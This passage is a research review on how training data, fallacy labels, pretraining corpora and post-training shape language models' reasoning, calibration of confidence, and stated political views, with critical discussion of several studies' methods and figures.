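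They also had Llama 3 revise its answers after criticism. When it criticized itself, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds Llama 3 skipped steps about as rarely as it had originally. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out wrong facts and faulty logic, so the improvement doesn't show how much of its own ability Llama 3 had kept.

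The researchers conclude that the damage goes deeper than the format of the answers. It is also possible that the model can still reason but no longer does so by default. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that models seemed to have lost. The paper argues that accuracy at a single point in training can't show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

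The Alpaca examples were general instructions, chosen because they weren't tailored to the tests. They are a fair check on whether ordinary further training removes the effect, but they don't reliably show whether the model still had the ability. A few hundred worked science problems might have restored much more of it.

### Training on valid arguments

If text without reasoning can make a model skip steps, arguments that spell out every step might have the opposite effect. In 2020, Betz and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on such arguments. The largest had 762 million parameters, far too few to show how this training would affect a current model, but the experiment was an early test of the idea that a corpus should contain more sound reasoning.

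The researchers began with eight simple logical forms and wrote variants of them, for a total of 71. One variant chains two general statements together:

Every F is a G.
No G is an H.
Therefore, no F is an H.

A program then replaced the letters with terms from subjects such as relatives, football clubs and shampoo, and varied the wording of each line. In one example, Brad's workmates are all classmates of James, and none of James's classmates is a classmate of Theodore. It follows that none of Brad's workmates is a classmate of Theodore. Since the facts are arbitrary, the main thing to learn from these arguments is their form.

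Betz and colleagues mixed the arguments with an equal number of passages from news stories and books. The models still lost some general ability, as their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about half. The researchers suggested using a larger share of ordinary text.

The models then had to complete the conclusions of new arguments. Before the training, GPT-2 supplied the right final term 21% of the time. Models trained on only some of the argument forms did so 85% of the time on forms they had not seen, and 69% of the time when the subject matter and wording were new too. When the models also had to supply any "not" before the final term, accuracy rose from 11% to 60% on unseen forms, and to 46% when the subject matter and wording were also new. But the training also raised the rate at which the models wrote the exact opposite of the right conclusion, from 1.5% to 17% on familiar subjects.

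The researchers also wrote a test by hand, which states that every philosopher is mortal and that Hermes is not mortal, and leaves the model to complete the conclusion about Hermes. After training on three argument forms, which did not include this one, the largest model wrote that Hermes is not a philosopher in 100 out of 100 attempts, up from two before the training. The smallest model got it right twice after the same training.

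The benefits for other tests were uneven. Accuracy rose by 5 to 17 points on the GLUE diagnostics, which test whether one sentence follows from another, though the abstract gives the largest gain as 15 points. On SNLI, a similar test, the two smaller models gained up to 8 points, but the largest did worse. The training made no difference on a test of identifying an argument's unstated premise, or on LogiQA, a set of critical thinking questions from China's civil service exam.

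The last two tests are the closest to everyday argument. In the artificial arguments, every premise is stated, and the conclusion must be true if the premises are. To find the flaw in letter (c), a model has to judge how strongly one incident supports a claim about a whole city's drivers, which it can't do by checking the argument's deductive form.

The experiment also did not include a group of models trained on invalid arguments. A small change to the form above would have produced such arguments: "No F is a G. No G is an H. Therefore, no F is an H." This looks almost the same, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The training data for the two groups would then have differed almost only in whether the arguments were valid.

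### Fallacies that come with labels

Betz and colleagues suggested adding correctly diagnosed fallacies to the training text, and later researchers have tried something similar. A fallacy teaches a model different things depending on what surrounds it. Let S be the story about Mill Lane in letter (c), and C the conclusion that the city's motorists don't watch the road. Ordinary training on the letter raises

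P(C | S)

and so makes the model slightly more likely to draw the same kind of conclusion from the next such story. If the text first announces an example of hasty generalization, training raises

P(C | S, "hasty generalization")

and the model can associate the bad inference with that heading, much as it can associate facts with a source. P(C | S) without the heading needn't change much. If the model has to name the fallacy after reading the argument, training raises

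P("hasty generalization" | S, C)

which is practice in recognizing the mistake. In pretraining, a model would still learn to predict C on its way to the label, but post-training usually scores only the response.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reason from Fallacy*, used both kinds of labeled question. They collected 67 simple statements and had GPT-4 turn each into 12 arguments, each with a different type of fallacy. For example, it turned the statement that Peter visited China last year into an argument that all Europeans have been to China because Peter is a European. People then checked the results.

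The researchers turned these 804 arguments into multiple-choice questions. Some ask whether an argument contains a fallacy, or which of several sentences contains a particular fallacy. Others name a fallacy and ask which conclusion someone committing it would draw, or which premise they would start from. The fallacious choice is the right answer to these questions only because they name the fallacy.

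Li and colleagues then trained five open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on questions from four tests of logical reasoning. Adding 2,900 examples from the new dataset to the training data, including 500 logically correct sentences, raised every model's score on every test, by 0.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Llama 2 13B, for example, went from 45.6% to 47.9% on a newer version of LogiQA, and from 61.8% to 66.2% on FOLIO, a test of formal logic.

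Adding the same number of examples from LOGIC, a collection of fallacies found online, lowered the score in 14 of the 20 combinations. Li and colleagues think this is because a model learns little from identifying a fallacy without working out why it is one. But they also describe LOGIC as unclean, with some entries that are quiz questions or definitions. One drop, from 69% to 41%, is so much larger than the rest that it may reflect a problem with the training rather than with the fallacies.

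The gains also call for caution because the added examples were multiple-choice questions about logic, like those in two of the tests, and no group of models practiced on similar questions without fallacies. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, including fallacies lowered later scores.

Fallacies can also serve as examples of what not to write. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, took 1,968 short arguments and had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each. This gave them 7,872 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected argument. In simplified form, training on such pairs reduces

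−log σ(β × [log P(preferred | topic) − log P(rejected | topic)])

where σ converts a number into a probability, as before, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the rejected argument becomes less probable relative to the preferred one. Next-token training on the same fallacious argument would make it more probable.

The researchers compared their own method, FIPO, with several methods based on such pairs. FIPO also trains the model to identify the type of fallacy in each rejected argument, with more weight on common types. They then used GPT-4 to check 400 new arguments from each model for fallacies.

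After Llama 2 7B was trained only on the good arguments, 34.5% of the arguments it wrote were fallacious. The standard preference methods lowered this to between 26% and 31%, and FIPO lowered it to 17%. For Mistral 7B, another open model, FIPO lowered the figure from 32.5% to 19.5%, while DPO, a widely used preference method, raised it slightly.

Most of FIPO's improvement came from a drop in hasty generalizations, from 27.5% of Llama 2's arguments to 7%. Appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 1% to 2.5%. The improvement was smaller on 100 topics from another source, where the share of fallacious arguments fell from 58% to 45%. On those topics, the preference method that FIPO builds on produced a higher share of fallacious arguments (63%) than no preference training did.

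These figures depend on GPT-4's judgment. A majority of human raters agreed with it in 95.5% of cases, but they were asked whether GPT-4's answer was right instead of classifying the arguments themselves. All the arguments were also only about 5 to 20 words long, which leaves little room to give reasons or to judge them.

A simpler test suggests that the model already had much of this ability. Without the extra training, Llama 2 gave fallacious arguments on 55% of 100 topics. When the prompt defined the fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them, the figure fell to 21%. A prompt that short can't teach much logic, so the model had probably already learned from its corpus to argue both well and badly, and the prompt led it to argue well more often. Training with labels may work partly the same way.

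Neither Li and colleagues nor Mouchel and colleagues trained models on the same fallacies without labels. Their results show that labeled fallacies can be useful, but not how much harm unlabeled ones do.

### Tracing biased judgment back to pretraining

The experiments described so far gave further training to models that had already finished pretraining, but most of the bad arguments a model is trained on are in its pretraining data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether flaws in a model's judgment come from pretraining or from later training.

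They studied 32 cognitive biases, patterns of irrational judgment that psychologists know from people. Many of these are inconsistencies in reasoning. In the framing effect, for example, a model might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. Belief bias, which is even more closely related to bad arguments, means letting prior beliefs about a conclusion affect one's judgment of whether the argument for it is valid.

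To measure a bias, the researchers compare a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version that should trigger the bias. For example, one neutral question asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. If the model gives higher answers to the second version, the irrelevant number has influenced it. The score is the average difference between the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no systematic bias.

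Pretraining the same model on different corpora would have been too expensive, so Itzhak and colleagues swapped the later training data. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose existing assistant versions had been finetuned on different instruction sets, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They trained both models on both sets, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. If the biases come from the instructions, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases when both are trained on Flan, but if they come from pretraining, OLMo's biases should be similar whichever set it is trained on.

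The researchers treated each model's bias scores as a point in space and checked which grouping fit the points better. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares each model's average distance a to the others in its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a value near 0 means they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. A more detailed version, with thousands of scores for individual scenarios, gave 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006 for the same three groupings.

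Pretraining explains the biases slightly better than the instructions do, but the groups overlap heavily either way. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two sets of instructions. The random seed mattered too. Even after averaging over three seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original OLMo and T5 assistants.

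The results for belief bias suggest that the base model determined the direction of the bias and later training made it appear. On logically valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After each was trained on its own instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 still scored above it. However, the base models could have scored near zero simply because they didn't follow the questions well.

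The "pretraining" difference between OLMo and T5 includes their size and design as well as their corpora, and nobody measured how much biased reasoning either corpus contained. People's biased judgments are a plausible source of the models' biases, since the two are similar, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other differences between the models.

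## How training text shapes a model's confidence

Post-training seems to affect overconfidence more than it affects the cognitive biases. Base models are often well calibrated on factual questions, and much of the overconfidence in the assistants built from them appears during post-training. The pretraining corpus may still affect how a model expresses confidence, because the model first learns to use phrases such as "clearly" and "I think" from it.

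### Two kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer. When an answer has several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence expressed in the words a model writes about its answer, such as "I'm certain" or "90%." The model generates these words as it does any others, and they may not match the probability it assigns to the answer.

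*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence that four models, all now old, stated in their answers with the probabilities they assigned to them. The researchers asked real search-engine questions and told the models to mark each answer "certain" or "uncertain." ChatGPT got 42% of the questions right but marked 79% of its answers "certain," and 42% of all its answers were both certain and wrong. When the researchers instead counted an answer as certain only if its probability passed a threshold, that figure fell to 13%. They had tuned the threshold on similar questions, which gave the probabilities an advantage. Across individual answers, the two kinds of confidence correlated at only 0.22 to 0.37, depending on the model.

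The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, but only 45 answers (75%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 60%, and 22 answers (55%) are right. The error is

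0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

so the model's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. A low error doesn't make confidence useful, though. This model got 67 answers right, so it could reach an error of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 67%, and nobody would know which answers to check.

### What arguments teach about certainty

People who argue usually want to persuade. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers strengthen their wording to be persuasive and soften it to be polite, especially toward a manager or a teacher. How strongly people word a claim therefore depends only partly on the evidence. The writer of letter (c) claims that one incident "shows" that the city's motorists don't watch the road, when even "suggests" would be too strong. Training on the letter makes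 a model slightly more likely to write "shows" after a single anecdote.

Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. A pretraining document seldom includes the later discovery that a confident claim was wrong. If the council later publishes figures on driver attention, they will be in a different document and won't affect the training loss on the word "shows". A model can learn much more from a page of trivia that prints the answers under the questions.

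Overconfident writing should affect the two kinds of confidence to different degrees. Next-token training pushes the probability of an answer toward the share of documents that give it, however firmly they are worded, so a model can learn accurate probabilities from overconfident text if most of it is right. But if nine documents in ten repeat a myth, the model could give the myth a probability of about 0.9, and its calibration error on a test made up of such myths could be close to 0.9.

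A model learns when to write "I'm certain" from the contexts in which people wrote it, so the confidence it expresses in words is not directly tied to whether its claims are true.

### Hedges and boosters

Linguists call expressions that weaken a claim hedges ("maybe") and those that strengthen it boosters ("undoubtedly"). In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted how often a few of these expressions appear in the question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange that are part of the Pile, an open text corpus.

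| Phrases | Per million words of questions | Per million words of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure," "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be," "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help used phrases expressing certainty more than twice as often as people giving it. One reason is that these phrases often don't express certainty about the answer. Someone who writes "I'm sure it's a simple error" doesn't know what the error is. The researchers also read 100 posts containing "100%" and found that 44 used it with a negation, as in "not always 100% reliable." Only three of the 100 expressed complete certainty.

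Zhou and colleagues added 50 phrases to trivia questions for GPT-3. Its accuracy averaged 47% after phrases that expressed uncertainty and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. On one set of questions, it answered 42% correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

This may be because GPT-3 learned that people who sound certain on these sites often don't know the answer. But the researchers varied only the prompts, so the link to the training corpus is a guess. Much of the difference came from phrases that presuppose the answer, such as "We realize it's," which are odd after a trivia question. On one set of questions, the gap was about three points in GPT-4 and nearly eight in GPT-3.

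*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding "possibly" to a statement improved calibration more consistently than adding a phrase such as "I'm 0% confident." One explanation the paper offers is that numerical phrases are less common in training text, so models interpret them less reliably.

The mix of hedges and boosters also depends on the kind of text. Ulmer and colleagues found that "100%" was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotes from people who were absolutely certain, and that "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated the strength of claims in journal articles and found the weakest in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences. A model could learn from this to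 hedge by subject, which would often be reasonable. But opinion columns cover many of the same subjects as social science, presumably with fewer hedges.

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether models copy these habits by asking six commercial models questions and ranking the expressions of certainty in their answers by frequency. These rankings correlated moderately with those from the text collections, at 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers couldn't check whether the models had trained on those collections, and any two large samples of English would probably have some frequent phrases in common.

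In the same study, researchers asked the models identical trivia questions but used the prompt to assign them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. The calibration of the models' stated confidence varied drastically between roles, although their training text had not changed.

### Tracing stated confidence to documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace verbalized confidence to particular documents. They call their method TracVC. A model first answers a question, and a second prompt asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct. A search program then looks through the training data for two sets of documents:

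- The content set contains the ten documents that best match the words of the question and answer.
- The confidence set contains the ten that best match the words of the second prompt and the number the model gave.

The search program ranks documents by shared words, with no attempt to match meaning. The researchers ran it separately on pretraining and post-training data.

TracVC next estimates how much each document influenced the model. It compares the gradient for the document with the gradient for the test exchange, meaning the question, answer, second prompt and stated confidence together:

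influence = (g_doc · g_test) / (‖g_doc‖ × ‖g_test‖)

Here g_doc and g_test are the two gradients. The result is 1 if training on the document and on the exchange would change the model in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. To save computation, the researchers calculated gradients only for the parameters that represent the input tokens.

Finally, they compared every document in the content set with every document in the confidence set, for a total of 100 pairs per question. They measured content grounding as the number of pairs in which the content document had more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence document did. A ratio above 1 means that documents about the subject usually had more influence. The table gives the ratios for five sets of trivia and science questions. The last column shows the combined ratio as a share of pairs.

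| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Pairs won by content documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

In a small majority of pairs, documents that only shared words with the confidence prompt influenced OLMo2-13B more than documents about the question did. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may copy the language of certainty without learning when certainty is justified. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but they tested only one model of that size.

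Other ways of summarizing the same estimates give less clear results. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential document for more than half of the questions came from the confidence set in its pretraining data. But when the researchers averaged the influence of all ten documents in each set, the content set had the higher average.

Leaving the stated confidence out of the test exchange barely changed the ratios, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. The small change may also mean the estimates mostly reflect the question and the prompt, since the stated number is only a few tokens long.

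The estimates also can't prove that any document caused a model's confidence. Nobody removed the documents and retrained the model, and in tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, tracing methods did poorly at finding the sources of facts. TracVC uses only the documents that the word search finds, which are a tiny part of the corpus. The paper lists the same pretraining corpus for both OLMo2 models, so the corpus alone can't explain why one has a ratio below 1 and the other above 1.

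The confidence set is also a poor proxy for overconfident argument, because it consists of text that resembles a request for a probability. The argument in letter (c) is far too confident, but it contains no words like "probability" or "correct," so the search would almost never retrieve it.

### Does filtering change calibration?

Quality filters could change a model's confidence by changing the mix of tones in its training text. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text. The mixtures combined three web corpora (RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's corpus) with three proportions of web text, code and reference material. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on instructions.

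The striking result concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu, the web text rated useful for teaching, had these effects:

| | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Change in the correlation of confidence with accuracy | −0.80 (from 0.68 to −0.12) | +0.16 |

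Strict filtering appears to make the smaller model more accurate but its confidence a much less reliable guide to whether it is right. In the larger model, both effects reverse. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't choose training data based on small models alone, which seems fair.

Conclusions about calibration are harder to draw. The researchers correlated a model's accuracy on each benchmark with its average confidence on that benchmark. Calibration error instead measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that scores 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on four tests, with average confidence of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, has a correlation of 1 but is overconfident by 30 points on every test. Another model might score 60%, 61%, 62% and 63% with average confidence of 63%, 62%, 61% and 60%. Its correlation is −1, but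 its average confidence is within three points of its accuracy on every test.

The correlations also rest on very little data. The inference category has only four benchmarks, one with just 56 questions, so each model contributes four points. If accuracy and confidence were unrelated and roughly normally distributed, a correlation based on four points would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it would be at least as far from zero as 0.68 about a third of the time. Each web corpus appears in three mixtures, which helps a little, but the mixtures all share the same four benchmarks.

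The mixtures with RefinedWeb and those with FineWeb-Edu also took their code from different collections, so the filter wasn't the only thing that changed. Even a solid result would reflect differences in topic, format and register as well as any difference in how the writers argued.

Fan and colleagues also checked, for each benchmark, whether the pretraining mixtures that made a model more confident before fine-tuning also did so afterward. The average correlation was 0.68 for the small models and 0.39 for the larger ones. Pretraining text therefore seems to affect confidence even after fine-tuning, though less so in the larger models. Each correlation is based on nine mixtures, and even the larger models are tiny by current standards.

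### Changing the hedges themselves

The direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents would be edited to claim no more than their evidence supports. For example, "shows" in letter (c) might become "could be a sign." Researchers would then measure the calibration of both kinds of confidence. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but a few studies have done parts of it.

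*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an artificial corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 20% of the answers to its factual questions are refusals, corrections or hedges. The paper argues that without these, a model would learn to always answer, because every question in its training would come with a confident reply. The corpus also includes written reasoning with symbols that mark steps as certain or uncertain.

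The researchers retrained a 600-million-parameter model without the reasoning. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, but its score on *TruthfulQA*, which tests common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points. The marks of certainty in the reasoning may have helped the original model, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the rest of the reasoning was removed too. It also measured accuracy, not calibration.

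*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a post-training method that teaches a model to report its own uncertainty faithfully. The method estimates how confident the model is in its answer, adds a hedge of matching strength and trains the model on the result. A model that reports its uncertainty faithfully will still state a myth confidently if it is confident that the myth is true.

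*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* is the only controlled pretraining study in this group that measured calibration error. In its experiments with artificial grammars, the error fell as training went on, and adding labels about the source of the text made no significant difference. The study didn't vary hedging in the training text.

### What post-training changes

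Base models are mostly not overconfident on trivia, which suggests that confident prose in the training text is not the main cause of overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and the assistants built from them on 22,267 factual questions. It measured calibration error using the probabilities of the answers, and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

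| Model | Error, base | Error, assistant | Confident wrong answers, base | Confident wrong answers, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

All of these base models learned from large amounts of human writing, which surely included plenty of overconfident argument, yet their probabilities differed from their accuracy by 2 to 10 points on average. The assistants were off by 26 to 40 points. Their accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, which suggests that the questioning method may have disadvantaged them.

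Huang and colleagues checked this by giving three assistants the same plain prompts as the base models, without the usual chat format. Mistral-7B's confident wrong answers dropped from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for its base model. A Llama 3 model's dropped from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for its base model. The paper attributes most of the increase over the base models to changes in the models' parameters. But by these counts, only about half of Mistral's increase and 15% of Llama's remained without the chat format, so the format matters as well as the parameters.

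The training objective may contribute to overconfidence. In preference training, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, even when the model has little basis for the preferred one. When Huang and colleagues limited this gap, Mistral-7B's confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with the standard method.

Rewards for correct answers can have a similar effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, more than admitting ignorance. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on math problems made Qwen3-8B more accurate but raised its calibration error on competition questions from 0.312 to 0.362.

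Training on example answers seems to harm calibration less, at least with suitable examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on the same data in three ways, and the version trained to imitate example answers had an average calibration error of only 0.034. The paper attributes this to imitation, like pretraining, rewarding a model for matching the frequencies in its data. However, the data covered the same tasks as the tests and included practice at judging answers, so ordinary instruction data might not work as well.

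Ulmer and colleagues checked 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more boosters than hedges in three of them. They also describe earlier work on reward models, which predict the answers people prefer and guide some kinds of post-training. Those models scored plain statements above statements with boosters and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training an assistant to maximize such scores would teach it to drop its hedges, regardless of what it had learned from the corpus.

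Post-training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on human preferences hurt the calibration of answer probabilities but improved that of stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training aimed at calibration cut the error of stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The model became far better at recognizing its wrong answers, so any habits it had picked up earlier weren't hard to change.

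*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small group of components inside language models that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. All the models it tested had been through post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training created the components.

Recent assistants can report their confidence fairly accurately without special training. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer trivia questions and state their confidence. On 99 questions, the calibration errors were 0.029 and 0.048. The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so the study can't show how well they recognize errors in general. Rewording the request for confidence while keeping the answer fixed changed the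 stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average.

Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times, and in four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three attempts repeated the same wrong answer. They didn't trace the errors to training text, but a misconception common in the corpus could produce this pattern, much as the single false rule did in Krestnikov's experiments.

All of these tests use questions with agreed answers. A model can sound more or less certain about whether a city should lower its speed limit, but calibration error has no obvious meaning for such a question because nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

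## How argumentative text shapes the opinions a model states

Researchers can measure which side a model takes on a contested question such as a speed limit. The model's stated views usually resemble the balance of positions in its training text. It is harder to show that the text caused those views, and harder still to tell whether the quality of the arguments affected them.

### Measuring a stated view

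The simplest way to measure a model's stated opinions is to give it a political questionnaire once and record its answers. But a model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The answers also depend on how the questions are worded and the order of the options.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used three question formats, varied the order of the options and sampled five answers to each version, for 30 answers per question. But the models had to choose between two options, and the paper cites research showing that they may respond differently when they can answer freely.

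If a user's question contains an argument, the model's answer may partly reflect that argument rather than the training text. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) describes a way to measure this effect by asking a model for its opinion on a claim, first with no argument and then with an argument for or against the claim, and counting how often the opinion moves toward the argument or switches sides.

Ceron and colleagues varied the wording more than most. They took political statements from voting advice applications, which help people find the party closest to their views, in seven European countries. One example is a proposal for free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They wrote 72 versions of each statement by combining 12 sets of instructions with six wordings: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They collected 2,160 answers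 per statement.

They then calculated a stance score for each of eight policy issues:

stance = (1/n) × (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ)

Here n is the number of statements on the issue, and r is the model's average response to a statement, from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees). The value of a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy, and −1 if it means opposing it. If a model scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two statements that favor more welfare spending and −0.6 on one that favors cuts, its stance on welfare is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.6.

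The negated and reversed wordings help expose a model that agrees with everything. On a single statement, such a model would support the policy in four wordings and oppose it in two. If all six counted equally, it would score 0.33 instead of 1. The score still wouldn't be zero, but statements that run in the opposite direction would offset some of the error.

A score near 1 or −1 means that the model is consistent, not that its position is extreme. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model might be evenly balanced or might have failed to follow the instructions, as base models often do.

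### How much political text leans each way

Ceron and colleagues posted their study in September 2025 and have since revised it. The current version covers Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training data barely overlaps. The researchers drew uniform random samples of about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, then removed those not in English. They processed one post-training dataset in full.

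Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labeled each document left, right or neutral. A document counted as left or right if at least one model labeled it that way. If one labeled it left and the other right, Gemma's label took precedence.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
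| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preferred and rejected answers, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text is more one-sided.

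On 2,923 news articles that people had labeled, the classifier mislabeled 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones, mostly as neutral. If it makes the same errors on web pages, the true ratios are higher than those in the table.

Neutral documents mislabeled as political could matter more. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, since the classifier labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political in total. But neutral pages are so common that even if it mislabeled only 2% of them, they would make up nearly a third of the documents labeled left or right. The classifier did better on 145 documents from a training corpus, but all of those were political, so that test doesn't measure how often it mislabels neutral ones.

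As another check, they counted documents from major US news outlets in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, but 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) were left-leaning. The skew probably reflects which outlets are popular online as much as anything developers did.

To compare documents with models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each document supported or opposed each of the eight policies. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus gets a score of

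(S − O) / (S + O)

The table below applies this to the counts for RefinedWeb.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
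| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

On 200 test documents, the stance classifier had an average precision of 78% (the share of its labels that were right) and an average recall of 84% (the share of real cases it found). Its precision was lowest on law and order, at 69%. The two people who labeled the documents disagreed fairly often, especially about financial policy.

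### What the correlation shows

The correlation between the datasets' scores and the models' scores averaged 0.88 but varied by model. It was 0.91 to 0.96 for the versions of Olmo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and the margin of error for its correlation includes zero. Pythia also leaned slightly toward restricting migration, although more documents in its training data, the Pile, oppose that policy than support it.

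Because each correlation rests on only eight issues, the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

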